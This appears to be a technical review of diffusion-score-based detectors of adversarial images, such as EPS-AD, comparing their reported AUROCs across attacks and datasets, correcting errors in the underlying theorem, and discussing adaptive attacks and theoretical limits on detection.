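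They argue that the denoiser's error, unlike the score norm, must always be larger on out-of-distribution images, but their inequality doesn't establish this. It shows that a denoiser trained on familiar images does worse on unfamiliar ones than a denoiser trained on the unfamiliar ones would. Detection requires the same denoiser to do worse on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and it may not if the unfamiliar images are simpler and therefore easier to denoise.

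EigenScore would probably need different settings to detect attacks, because its ablations use timesteps 100 to 300, where S-N could barely detect attacks on CIFAR-10. With three directions, five timesteps and 20 draws, even a single round of improvement also takes 600 passes through the network, 30 times as many as EPS-AD takes on CIFAR-10.

Zhou and colleagues tested a related idea on attacks. They measured how a classifier's features respond to added noise, using the MMD to compare the covariances of those features in recent images with the covariances in clean ones. Against PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, with a 5% false-alarm rate, this detected 49% of windows of ten attacked images, compared with 29% for the MMD on the features themselves. A simpler statistic, based on how widely the features spread across the images in a window, detected all of the attacked windows without any added noise.

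## What the experiments show about averaging

Zhang and colleagues tested S-N, EPS-N and EPS-AD against 12 attacks. Six were FGSM, BIM and PGD, each with a max-norm and a Euclidean budget. The others were CW, AutoAttack, Minimum-Margin (a faster relative of AutoAttack), and MIM, TIM and DI-MIM, three variants of BIM that transfer better to other classifiers. As before, each AUROC compares 500 natural images with attacked versions of 500 others. The iterative attacks took only five steps, so longer attacks could be stronger.

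### Near-perfect detection

On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, EPS-AD had an AUROC of 1.0000 for all 12 attacks. At 1/255, its AUROC ranged from 0.955 to 0.9997, while no older detector exceeded 0.88 and S-N was close to guessing. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, EPS-AD had an AUROC of at least 0.999, but S-N also reached at least 0.967, so the ImageNet results are better evidence for the value of averaging.

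An AUROC of 1.0000 means that at most 12 of the 250,000 pairs of images were ranked in the wrong order, but the detector could still raise false alarms in use. Even if a threshold flagged none of the 500 natural images, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%. Showing that the rate is much lower would take tens of thousands of natural images.

EPS-AD's weakest result at 1/255 was an AUROC of 0.955, against CW. If natural and attacked images have Gaussian values with equal spread, EPS-AD would catch about 53% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

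### What averaging adds to the score norm

EPS-N and S-N both reduce the score to its length, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of averaging. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 12 attacks.

| Images and budget | S-N | EPS-N | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.949 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 0.874 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
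| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.539 | 0.610 | 0.984 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, most of the improvement comes with EPS-N. On ImageNet at 1/255, most of it comes with EPS-AD, and EPS-N is still worse than the three older detectors that use the classifier's internal features.

The benefit also depends on the attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, EPS-N raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.998 for PGD and from 0.915 to 0.994 for AutoAttack. Of the 12 attacks, EPS-N did worse than S-N only on the Euclidean version of FGSM, where it lowered the AUROC from 0.883 to 0.819. No other T that Zhang and colleagues tried gave EPS-N a higher AUROC on this attack.

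Like S-N, EPS-N seems to respond to the noise that PGD's random start leaves in the image. With a Euclidean budget, its AUROC was 0.999 for PGD but 0.717 for BIM, which has no random start. EPS-AD detected both attacks perfectly at 4/255, so leaving out the random start would not help an attacker evade it.

Averaging also helped in the cleaning experiments of Sun and colleagues, but robust accuracy rose only with the gradual rule.

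### Adding noise can reverse the ranking

EPS-N differs from S-N in two ways, because it adds noise to the image and also combines several noise levels. With T = 1 there is only one noise level and one copy, so the added noise is the only difference left. Zhang and colleagues report this case for the Euclidean version of FGSM at 4/255:

| Highest timestep T | EPS-N, CIFAR-10 | EPS-N, ImageNet | EPS-AD, CIFAR-10 | EPS-AD, ImageNet |
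|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.511 |
| 5 | 0.802 | 0.437 | 0.699 | 0.566 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.622 | 0.957 | 0.691 |
| 20 | 0.992 | 0.748 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| 50 | 0.992 | 0.819 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.819 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

On CIFAR-10, S-N has an AUROC of 0.951 at timestep 1. Adding noise lowers this to 0.235, so the attacked image has the shorter score in about 77% of pairs.

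Zhang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. It may occur because the denoiser averages over possible clean images, so when it is less certain, it predicts less noise and gives a shorter score. Fine detail makes the noise harder to predict. If an attack looks like fine detail at this noise level, it would shorten the score of a noised copy, even though it lengthens the score of the raw image.

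Including higher noise levels corrects the ranking, but on CIFAR-10 the average has to extend to timestep 20 before it beats S-N's best result. Even then, the AUROC is 0.992 for the average and 0.989 for S-N, a difference that could be due to chance.

Averaging makes the choice of noise level less critical once T is large enough. On CIFAR-10, EPS-N still has an AUROC of 0.981 at T = 200, compared with 0.560 for S-N at timestep 200. This comparison favours averaging because an average up to timestep 200 includes all the lower timesteps, and the first 20 contribute almost half of the total length of the summed vectors. Averaging predicted noise instead of scores might make the results depend more on T.

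### Comparing whole vectors

EPS-AD replaces the norm with a trained comparison of whole vectors. On ImageNet, this change accounts for most of the improvement over S-N at 1/255, but slightly less than half of it at 4/255. To test whether the score matters, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of trained kernel to raw pixels. On ImageNet, at both 2/255 and 4/255, the AUROC was about 0.71 for all 12 attacks with raw pixels, compared with at least 0.998 with EPS vectors.

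The kernel therefore works well only with the score, but raw pixels may still contain enough evidence. Doubling the attack budget should make an attack easier to detect, yet it barely changed the result for raw pixels, which suggests that the kernel learned little about the attacks from them. A different network or different training settings might have done better.

The added noise contributes much less. Without it, the mean AUROC at 1/255 on ImageNet fell by 1.86 percentage points to 0.966. The drop was largest for the Euclidean version of BIM, at 4.8 points, and smallest for DI-MIM, at 0.3. Adding noise cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.4% to 1.6%, which is a useful improvement, but EPS-AD worked well without the noise.

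These experiments show that score vectors combined with a trained comparison detect the tested attacks very well. They do not show that the added noise is the main reason, and they do not isolate the effect of averaging. To isolate it, Zhang and colleagues would have had to train the same kernel on single score vectors from one well-chosen timestep, such as timestep 20 on ImageNet. Averaging would matter little if that detector came close to EPS-AD, while a much worse result would make their explanation far more convincing.

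### EPS-AD also depends on the noise level

EPS-AD is sensitive to T below a minimum value, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as insensitive. On ImageNet, its AUROC is 0.691 at T = 10 and 0.992 at T = 20. At T = 10 it is a worse detector than S-N, which reaches 0.853.

This jump probably occurs because the ImageNet network responds poorly to attacks at the lowest noise levels, as the S-N results also suggest, and timesteps 11 to 20 provide better evidence. Noise cancellation cannot explain it. Even if the denoiser removed the whole attack at every timestep, going from T = 10 to T = 20 would improve the ratio of the attack part to the random noise part by only about 6%, because the extra copies have short scores and add little to the sum.

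The kernel is another possible cause. It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues retrained it for each T. A kernel trained on averages up to timestep 50 might fail on averages up to timestep 10 because those vectors look different, even if they contain enough evidence to detect an attack.

### New attacks, classifiers and datasets

EPS-AD gets its highest AUROCs on ImageNet at 1/255 for the two versions of FGSM used to train the kernel. It puts 0.1% of pairs in the wrong order for these two attacks, compared with an average of 1.9% for the other ten. Training on an attack may therefore help, although FGSM is also one of the easier attacks for S-N and EPS-N to detect.

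The ten remaining attacks are a weak test of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues also trained three older detectors on only the two versions of FGSM and tested them on the other attacks on CIFAR-10. No AUROC was more than 0.034 below its value when the detectors were trained on each attack separately. These detectors have no special ability to generalise, so the small drops probably mean that the attacks resemble one another.

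Changing the classifier under attack had more effect on the older detectors than on EPS-AD:

- For a vision transformer on ImageNet, a network built very differently from the other classifiers, EPS-AD had an AUROC of at least 0.999 at 4/255 for every attack except TIM, where it was 0.961.
- For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples, EPS-AD ranged from 0.941 to 0.9998 at 2/255, and TIM was again the hardest attack. The older detectors stayed between 0.56 and 0.76.

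TIM combines gradients over shifted copies of the image, which blurs the perturbation it adds. A smooth perturbation looks less like Gaussian noise, so a denoiser may remove less of it. An attacker trying to avoid score-based detection could therefore start by smoothing the perturbation.

The trained comparison made almost no difference for the classifier trained on adversarial examples. Over the ten attacks tested, the mean AUROC was 0.985 for EPS-N and 0.986 for EPS-AD. EPS-N, the simpler detector, may be enough for small photographs.

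Zhang and colleagues also tested EPS-AD on CIFAR-10 images with a score network trained on ImageNet. For attacks at 2/255, the mean AUROC was 0.991, the same as with the network trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that EPS-AD relies more on general properties of photographs, such as how fine detail usually looks, than on the exact distribution of CIFAR-10 images. Both datasets contain photographs of everyday objects and animals, so the result may not carry over to X-rays or satellite images.

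### Reruns on standard attacks

In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared their detector with EPS-AD. According to the paper's supplement, they used the models that Zhang and colleagues had published, followed their instructions, and tested 1,000 images per attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Iterative attacks took ten steps instead of five.

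The original results largely held up. At 4/255, the AUROC of EPS-AD on ImageNet ranged from 0.991 to 0.9998 for attacks that follow the classifier's gradient, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.9998. The slightly lower ImageNet results matter for a detector that screens many images, because an AUROC of 0.991 allows many more false alarms than one of 1.0000.

A 2026 comparison by Kaul, Babar and colleagues, *Provable Adversarial Detection*, reports less favourable results for EPS-AD on CIFAR-10. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The table shows the results for two classifiers.

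| Attack | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Square, which tries random changes without using gradients | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Patch, which alters one region of the image | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| AdvAD, which builds the change in many small diffusion-like steps | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| PGN, designed to carry over to other classifiers | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing the attack | 0.92 | 0.92 |

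F1 scores depend on the threshold, so they are not directly comparable with AUROCs. With equal numbers of natural and attacked images and equal error rates for both, an F1 score of 0.90 means the detector misclassifies 10% of each group. If the detector's outputs for both groups are Gaussian with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965. The true AUROC could be higher if the threshold was poorly chosen.

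Kaul and colleagues' detector compares an image's neighbours in the classifier's feature space with its neighbours after the pixel values are rounded to prime numbers. Its F1 scores on these attacks were between 0.93 and 0.98, and it tied with EPS-AD once, on PGD attacks against the vision transformer. EPS-AD was usually the best of the six existing detectors they tested and was more consistent than most. Several of the others did little better than flagging every image, which gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the images are attacks.

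Zhou and colleagues left EPS-AD out of their 2026 experiments because it judges images one at a time and has no explicit guarantee on false alarms.

These tests also don't show how EPS-AD treats harmless noise. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) tests EPS on CIFAR-10 in a comparison where some images contain random noise as strong as the attacks and count as harmless. This condition is useful because a detector that responds to any added noise can look excellent when all the natural images are clean.

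### Attacks made with generative models

EPS-AD fails most clearly on attacks that use an image generator. Wang and colleagues tested five such attacks. CDA, TTP and M3D use a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. Diff-Attack and Diff-PGD use a diffusion model. The table gives AUROCs on the ImageNet subset for EPS-AD, Perturbation Forgery (Wang and colleagues' own detector) and DIRE (a detector of AI-generated images).

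| Attack | Generator | EPS-AD | DIRE | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | GAN | 0.967 | 0.898 | 0.988 |
| TTP | GAN | 0.700 | 0.910 | 0.968 |
| M3D | GAN | 0.727 | 0.913 | 0.936 |
| Diff-Attack | Diffusion model | 0.470 | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| Diff-PGD | Diffusion model | 0.151 | 0.914 | 0.922 |

An AUROC of 0.151 is much worse than guessing. In 85% of pairs, EPS-AD scored the natural photograph as more suspicious than the one altered by Diff-PGD. Reversing the rule would detect Diff-PGD but miss nearly every standard attack.

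Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to generators making uneven changes, strong around edges and important objects but weak in the background. This fits the good result for CDA, whose changes cover the image more evenly, but it does not explain why Diff-PGD images look more natural than real photographs. That is probably because Diff-PGD passes the image through a few denoising steps of a diffusion model, which remove much of what another diffusion model would treat as noise. EPS-AD relies on that noise as evidence.

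EPS-AD can detect some attacks that are described as diffusion-based. In the tests by Kaul and colleagues, it did fairly well against AdvAD, which borrows the step-by-step structure of diffusion but does not run the image through a trained denoiser.

The failure could lie in the score vectors or in the kernel, which was trained only on FGSM. Retraining the kernel on EPS vectors from generative attacks would help show which. If detection improved, the score vectors already contained the evidence. Wang and colleagues used the published kernel, so their results show how the existing detector performs, not the best an EPS-based detector could do.

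EPS-AD performed better on altered faces. Its AUROC was 0.965 for an attack that follows the gradient of a face-recognition network, and between 0.926 and 0.958 for adversarial stickers, glasses and masks. The stickers, glasses and masks change only a limited area, so EPS-AD can detect at least some local attacks.

### Training on imitation attacks

Perturbation Forgery avoids diffusion models altogether. Its training procedure creates imitation attacks and teaches an ordinary image classifier to recognise them:

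1. Run FGSM on 1,000 images and fit a Gaussian distribution to the changes it makes.
2. For each training batch, shift the mean and covariance of this distribution at random and draw new noise from it.
3. Keep the noise only at edges within the important parts of each image.
4. Add this noise to half of the images in the batch, and train the classifier to tell them from the rest.

Perturbation Forgery had an AUROC between 0.986 and 0.994 on ImageNet against attacks that follow the gradient. Its classifier works directly on pixels, so EPS-AD's kernel got 0.71 on raw pixels because of the kernel, not because the image lacks evidence. Perturbation Forgery took 4.85 seconds for 100 images, compared with 397 seconds for EPS-AD.

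Restricting the noise to edges was essential for detecting most generative attacks. Without this restriction, the AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.523 for Diff-Attack and from 0.936 to 0.698 for M3D, but stayed at 0.987 for CDA.

Wang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that the noise distributions of all attacks within a budget are close together. They conclude that noise drawn from many distributions around FGSM's will cover the others. But the proof bounds the distance between two attacks using each one's distance from zero noise. Unaltered images are therefore as close to the attacks as the attacks are to one another, so closeness cannot explain why a detector can tell unaltered images from attacked ones. The evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

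In the same experiments, a detector trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only about 0.4 on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues had to find the noise settings by trial and error. They examined how some settings affected M3D and Diff-PGD, so the table's results for those two attacks may be somewhat optimistic.

### Reconstructing the image

Unlike EPS-AD, DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn the image into noise and reconstruct it, then compares the reconstruction with the original. Diffusion models tend to reconstruct generated images more accurately than real photographs, so an unusually small difference can be a sign that the image was generated. That may be why DIRE detects Diff-PGD, while EPS-AD ranks Diff-PGD images as less suspicious than clean ones.

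In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) turned natural and attacked images into noise with a deterministic version of the diffusion process, reconstructed the images from the noise, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of reconstruction apart. For each attack, they used 10,000 natural and 10,000 attacked images and trained on 80% of them.

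When the classifier was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC on ImageNet at 1/255 was 0.991 for PGD, higher than EPS-AD's 0.964, and 0.997 for AutoAttack. For CW it was 0.959. But the classifier had thousands of examples of the attack it was tested on, whereas EPS-AD had only FGSM examples.

That advantage disappears with new attacks. Lorenz and colleagues trained one classifier on five attacks together and report that it transfers very poorly to unfamiliar ones. They recommend using the method alongside other defences, not on its own.

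Reconstruction also takes far more computation. Its accuracy against PGD at 1/255 fell from 93% with 1,000 denoising steps to 80% with 500 and 53% with 250, barely better than guessing. EPS-AD needs only 50 passes on ImageNet.

Lorenz and colleagues report a perfect AUROC for detecting Diff-Attack, on which EPS-AD scored 0.470. But the attack shrinks images from 256 to 224 pixels, and they padded the attacked images with zeros to restore the original size. Unless the natural images had the same padding, the classifier could have learned to recognise the blank border instead of the attack.

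## What the theory proves and where it stops

Zhang and colleagues support the EPS with a theorem and a corollary. Both assume that natural images follow a Gaussian distribution in which every pixel value varies independently with the same variance. Photographs are very different, but the assumption gives the scores simple formulas that make it easy to check the proof and calculate how well each detector should work. In this model, the score norm is hardly better than guessing, although the real detectors do far better.

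### Theorem 1 and Corollary 1

Let natural images have mean μ, and let each pixel value have standard deviation σ_x. Such a Gaussian is isotropic, which means it has the same spread in every direction. The attack adds the same vector δ to every image. At timestep t the detector multiplies the image by γ_t and adds noise of size σ_t, so each pixel value of a noised natural image has variance

v_t = γ_t²σ_x² + σ_t².

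The score of a Gaussian is minus the deviation from the mean, divided by the variance. For a natural image with added Gaussian noise of variance v_t, each entry of the score therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/v_t.

Theorem 1 extends this to the EPS, the average of the scores over the timesteps:

- For natural images, the EPS is Gaussian with mean 0, and each entry has variance σ_S², the average of 1/v_t.
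- For attacked images, the variance is the same but the mean is −μ_S, where μ_S is the average of δ/v_t.
- The difference between the EPS of two natural images has mean 0, and the difference between a natural and an attacked image has mean μ_S. The variance is 2σ_S² in both cases.

The attack thus moves the whole cloud of EPS vectors without changing its shape.

Corollary 1 applies this to the Gaussian kernel with width h, the similarity measure in the plain version of EPS-AD. For any threshold η between 0 and 1, the probability that a natural and an attacked image have a similarity above η is

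P(Q < C), with C = −h² ln η / σ_S².

Q follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared Gaussian variables whose means need not be zero. A larger μ_S makes Q larger on average and high similarities rarer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the MMD is larger between natural and attacked images than among natural images.

### Errors in the proof

The proof adds δ to the image after the noising step, but the detector shrinks the perturbation along with the image, so the shift at timestep t should be γ_tδ/v_t. The error is small at the timesteps the detectors use, since γ_t is still about 0.985 at timestep 50, but at timestep 1,000 the proof's shift is about 150 times too large.

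The stated variance is also wrong, because it is an average of variances and not the variance of an average. If two independent numbers each have variance 1, their average has variance 1/2, but the formula in the theorem would give 1. For a detector that makes one noised copy at each of T timesteps, the correct variance of an EPS entry is

a²σ_x² + b²,

where a is the average of γ_t/v_t, and b² is the sum of σ_t²/v_t² divided by T². The first term comes from the image, which is the same in every copy. The second comes from the added noise and shrinks as the number of copies grows. The theorem therefore overstates the spread of the EPS and leaves out the cancellation of noise, which is the main reason to average.

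The corollary's proof divides the differences by √2·σ_S to give them variance 1 but doesn't divide their means. The squared means should add up to ‖μ_S‖²/(2σ_S²), not ‖μ_S‖². This correction doesn't change the conclusion that attacked images are less similar to natural ones on average.

These errors are easy to repair, but the fixed perturbation δ is a more serious problem because a real attack changes each image differently. If an attack adds δ to half the images and subtracts it from the other half, the mean of the EPS stays the same, even though each image changes as much as it would if δ were added to all of them.

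### The shift relative to the natural spread

Zhang and colleagues reject a single timestep because the shift and the variance both fall as t rises. But what matters is the ratio of the shift to the natural standard deviation. For the noise-free score, the shift has length ‖δ‖/σ_x² and the natural standard deviation is 1/σ_x, so the ratio is

‖δ‖/σ_x.

At timestep t, the shift has length γ_t‖δ‖/v_t and the standard deviation is 1/√v_t. The ratio becomes

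‖δ‖ / √(σ_x² + σ_t²/γ_t²),

which is lower for any amount of noise. For the average over T noised copies, the shift is a‖δ‖, and the corrected variance gives

‖δ‖ / √(σ_x² + b²/a²).

With more and more copies per timestep, b² approaches zero and the ratio returns to ‖δ‖/σ_x. It can never exceed that value.

The table gives the ratios for an attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255. The natural spread is for pixel values from 0 to 1, and the noise levels are those of the CIFAR-10 network, converted to the same scale.

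| Natural spread σ_x | No noise | Timestep 1 | Timestep 5 | Timestep 20 | Average of 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 3.47 | 3.44 | 3.48 |
| 0.01 | 87 | 77 | 51 | 22 | 82 |

The added noise is too small to matter when the natural spread is 0.25. With a spread of 0.01, it does a lot of damage, and averaging repairs most of it. The average doesn't beat the noise-free score in either case.

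Theorem 1 compares noised natural images with noised attacked ones, not noised images with raw ones. It therefore can't explain why adding noise helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, though they write that this benefit agrees with the theorem. In the theorem's model, adding noise only makes detection harder. The measured benefit must come from something the model leaves out, perhaps that a score network works better on the kind of noisy images it was trained on.

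Zhang and colleagues' formulas, as stated, don't support averaging over timesteps either. They give a ratio of ‖δ‖ times the square root of the average of 1/v_t. As long as the natural spread is below 1, v_t grows with t, so the best choice would be timestep 1 alone. But in the experiments, EPS-N did worse than chance when it used only timestep 1.

### What the model predicts for a small photograph

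The attack in the table has a Euclidean length of 0.87 and the natural spread is 0.25, so the ratio of length to spread is 3.48. A detector that knew δ could measure how far each score lies along δ and ignore all other directions. Its AUROC would be Φ(3.48/√2) = 0.993.

The score norm adds up the squared deviations of all 3,072 values without using the direction. In units of the natural variance, this sum averages 3,072 for natural images, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072), or about 78. The attack raises the average by 3.48², or about 12, which is 0.15 standard deviations, so the AUROC is about 0.54.

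EPS-AD with a Gaussian kernel does no better in this model. If the reference set is large, the average similarity between a test image y and the natural images is proportional to

exp(−‖S(y)‖² / (2(h² + σ_S²))).

This depends only on the length of S(y), so EPS-AD would rank images exactly as EPS-N does. Attacked images are less similar to natural images than natural images are to each other, as Corollary 1 states, but the difference is small. If two natural images exceed a similarity threshold half the time, a natural and an attacked image exceed it about 47% of the time. If all attacks shared the direction δ, a trained kernel could do better by learning it, but the corollary doesn't cover trained kernels.

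Real detectors do much better than these predictions. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, even S-N had an AUROC of at least 0.996 for every max-norm attack, compared with about 0.54 under the model.

### Directions in which natural images hardly vary

The isotropic model fails mainly because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by 4/255 leaves it looking like an ordinary photograph, because overall brightness varies a lot between photographs. Brightening and darkening alternate pixels by the same amount adds a faint checkerboard that almost no photograph contains, so this change is far easier to detect, even though it has the same length.

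If the natural spread were 0.01 instead of 0.25, the same attack would raise the sum of squared deviations by 87², or about 7,600. This increase is about 96 natural standard deviations, so the AUROC would be practically 1.

No set of photographs has such a small spread in every direction, but most directions may have little variation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured this with the participation ratio,

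(Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k²,

where λ_k is the variance of the images along the k-th principal direction. The ratio equals the number of directions if all variances are equal, and 1 if one direction has all the variance. For natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class it is about 10. For the isotropic model it would be 3,072.

A Gaussian with ten wide directions and 3,062 narrow ones has about the right participation ratio. Its spread is set to 4.4 in the wide directions and 0.01 in the narrow ones, which keeps the spread of an average pixel value at 0.25. If the attack is distributed evenly over all directions, 99.7% of its squared length falls in the narrow ones, and the squared score norm again rises by about 96 natural standard deviations. If the attack stays within the ten wide directions, the score norm barely changes, and even a detector given the exact perturbation would have an AUROC of only 0.56.

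The score norm is especially sensitive to narrow directions. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, give the score of a Gaussian with unequal variances. If an image deviates from the mean by u_k in direction k, that entry of the score at noise level σ is

−u_k / (λ_k + σ²).

A deviation of a given size therefore changes the score more in directions where natural images vary little. The noise level limits this effect, because deviations of the same size change the score about equally in all directions with a variance well below σ².

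This formula also helps explain why S-N depends on the timestep. In the isotropic model, changing the timestep rescales the score of every raw image by nearly the same factor, so the ranking of images stays the same, whereas unequal variances make the ranking change. Direction k contributes λ_k/(λ_k + σ²)² to the average squared norm for natural images, and this contribution is largest where λ_k equals σ². At higher noise levels, the norm therefore depends more on broad natural structure and less on fine patterns, which fits the collapse of S-N after timestep 20. The formula doesn't explain the poor results on ImageNet at timesteps 1 and 2, where exact scores should work well against attacks in narrow directions.

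### Do attacks use the narrow directions?

The explanation works only if real attacks change images in directions where natural images hardly vary. There is some evidence that they do. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that Hendrycks and Gimpel rescaled images so that every principal direction had the same natural variance. Adversarial images then varied more than clean ones in the directions that had the least natural variance before rescaling.

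*GeoDetect* (2026) found a similar pattern in the embeddings of models that process images and text together. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which such a model converts its inputs. Attacks put more of their energy into directions that clean embeddings rarely use. This is weaker evidence for score-based detectors because they work on pixels.

Some of the results for TIM also fit. TIM adds smooth patterns, which are common in natural images, so less of the change should fall in narrow directions. It was the hardest attack for EPS-AD to detect with the vision transformer at 4/255 and with the adversarially trained classifier at 2/255. But with the adversarially trained classifier at 4/255, two Euclidean attacks were slightly harder to detect.

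Unequal variances alone cannot explain EPS-N's AUROC of 0.235 on CIFAR-10 with T = 1. For Gaussian data with any variances, a fixed perturbation can't push the AUROC of the norm below 0.5, because shifting a Gaussian away from zero never makes short vectors more common. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore requires either non-Gaussian data or perturbations that depend on the image.

It is also unclear how well the Gaussian formula describes the networks at the noise levels the detectors use. Wang and Vastola found that it explains more than 99% of the learned score at noise levels above 1.08, but the detectors' σ is only about 0.17 at timestep 50. Wang and Vastola also tested the formula on random noise rather than noised photographs, so their result provides little evidence about attacked images.

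### Attackers who see the image first

In Theorem 1, the perturbation is the same whatever the image. Attackers normally see the image before they alter it, which can make even large changes undetectable. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, proves this for the isotropic Gaussian. The attacker has to make a change of Euclidean length R and proceeds as follows:

1. Find all points that lie at distance R from the image and are as far from the mean as the image is.
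2. Pick one of them at random.

The altered image is as far from the mean as the original, and its direction from the mean is still completely random. It therefore follows exactly the same Gaussian distribution as natural images, so no detector can do better than guessing. The construction fails only if the image lies within R/2 of the mean. This practically never happens in the example with 3,072 pixel values, where R/2 is 0.43 and natural images lie about 14 from the mean.

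*Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) shows that an attacker who may add any vector above a minimum length can escape detection with a change of up to about 2√n standard deviations, where n is the number of values. The attacker does this by replacing the image with its reflection through the mean. For the small photograph, this length is about 28, or 32 times that of the attack at 4/255.

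These attackers only have to stay hidden, whereas an adversarial example also has to fool a classifier. In the isotropic model, an attacker can sometimes do both. One example is an attack on a two-class linear classifier whose boundary passes through the mean and whose weights all have the same magnitude. Reflecting an image in the boundary flips its predicted label but keeps its distance from the mean, so the score norm doesn't change. The reflection changes every pixel value by the same magnitude, which is at most 4/255 for about 92% of images. Real photographs don't have this symmetry, so the same reflection would usually leave visible traces.

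Smirnov also considers an attacker who must move every value up or down by the same amount, as FGSM does. If the attacker picks the signs in advance, the norm reveals changes well above n^(−1/4) standard deviations, or about 9/255 for the small photograph. If the attacker sees the image first, changes below π/√(2 ln n) standard deviations, or about 50/255, can stay hidden. Both thresholds are limits for large n, so the figures for the photograph, which has 3,072 values, are rough.

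Two distributions with the same mean and variance can also differ a lot in how large a change an attacker can hide. Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, tests for the same kind of attack by adding up cos(πx_j/r) over all values x_j, where r is the size of the change. Moving a value by r in either direction flips the sign of its cosine, so an attack that moves every value by r flips the sign of the whole sum. The test fails if the attacker varies the size of the changes. For independent Gaussian values, it guarantees error rates below 10% once the change reaches about 79/255. For a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the same calculation gives about 28/255.

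### Results that are still missing

The existing theorems leave four gaps for score-based detectors. Kaul and colleagues present their detector as provable, but it doesn't use the score.

- **Realistic image distributions.** Mendelson and colleagues prove that large enough changes are detectable for any distribution. Their matching result on undetectable changes requires values that are independent, symmetric and bounded, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. A useful theorem would allow unequal variances and several clusters, and would have to say how much of an attack falls in narrow directions.

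- **Errors of the score network.** Theorem 1 uses exact scores. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, show for linear denoisers that the time needed to learn a direction is roughly inversely proportional to its variance, so a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. The network would then learn last the directions that matter most for detection. In their experiments the same law held for networks with fully connected layers, but convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, learned many directions almost at once. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) does include network error in its analysis of a different detector. It treats the error as Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, which would miss this problem, and it compares average outputs, not error rates.

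- **The range of noise levels.** No theorem says which timesteps to use or how much weight to give each. The isotropic model favours the least noise, but the experiments on ImageNet favour timesteps of 20 or more. Dennehy and colleagues proved that intermediate noise can help when scores are imprecise, but for estimating the shares of a mixture. A similar result for detection would have to weigh the network's errors at low noise against the loss of fine detail at high noise.

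- **Error rates under attack.** Corollary 1 gives the probability that one pair of images is similar, for one fixed perturbation. A guarantee would have to limit both false alarms and missed attacks for every perturbation within the budget, including those chosen with knowledge of the image and the detector. By Tramèr's argument, a strong guarantee of this kind would also imply a classifier that is robust at half the budget, so it is unlikely to follow from a small extension of Theorem 1.

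## Testing against informed attackers and unfamiliar inputs

No theorem limits how often an informed attacker gets past a score-based detector, so robustness has to be tested by experiment. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, must both make the classifier mislabel an image and make the detector accept it. Either goal is easy alone, since ordinary attacks fool the classifier and an unaltered image passes the detector as often as any other natural image.

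Nearly all the attacks used to test EPS-AD are designed only to make the classifier give the wrong label. These include AutoAttack and Minimum-Margin, which Zhang and colleagues call adaptive even though neither takes the detector into account.

### The adaptive test of EPS-AD

Zhang and colleagues did run one test in which the attacker had full access to both the classifier and EPS-AD. It used PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. The attack tried to maximise

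ℓ − α · MMD²,

where ℓ is the classifier's loss, MMD² is the distance that EPS-AD computes for the image, and α is the weight on evading the detector. The table gives the AUROC for six of the nine weights they tried, and the attack's success rate for the two weights where they report it.

| Weight α | AUROC of EPS-AD | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 96% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.9859 | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.9353 | – |
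| 10⁻³ | 0.9284 | – |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.9145 | – |
| 1 | 0.9154 | 4% |

The success rate must count only wrong labels, since at α = 0 the detector recognises practically every attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that EPS-AD is robust. They think that making an image's EPS resemble those of natural images also makes the image less likely to fool the classifier.

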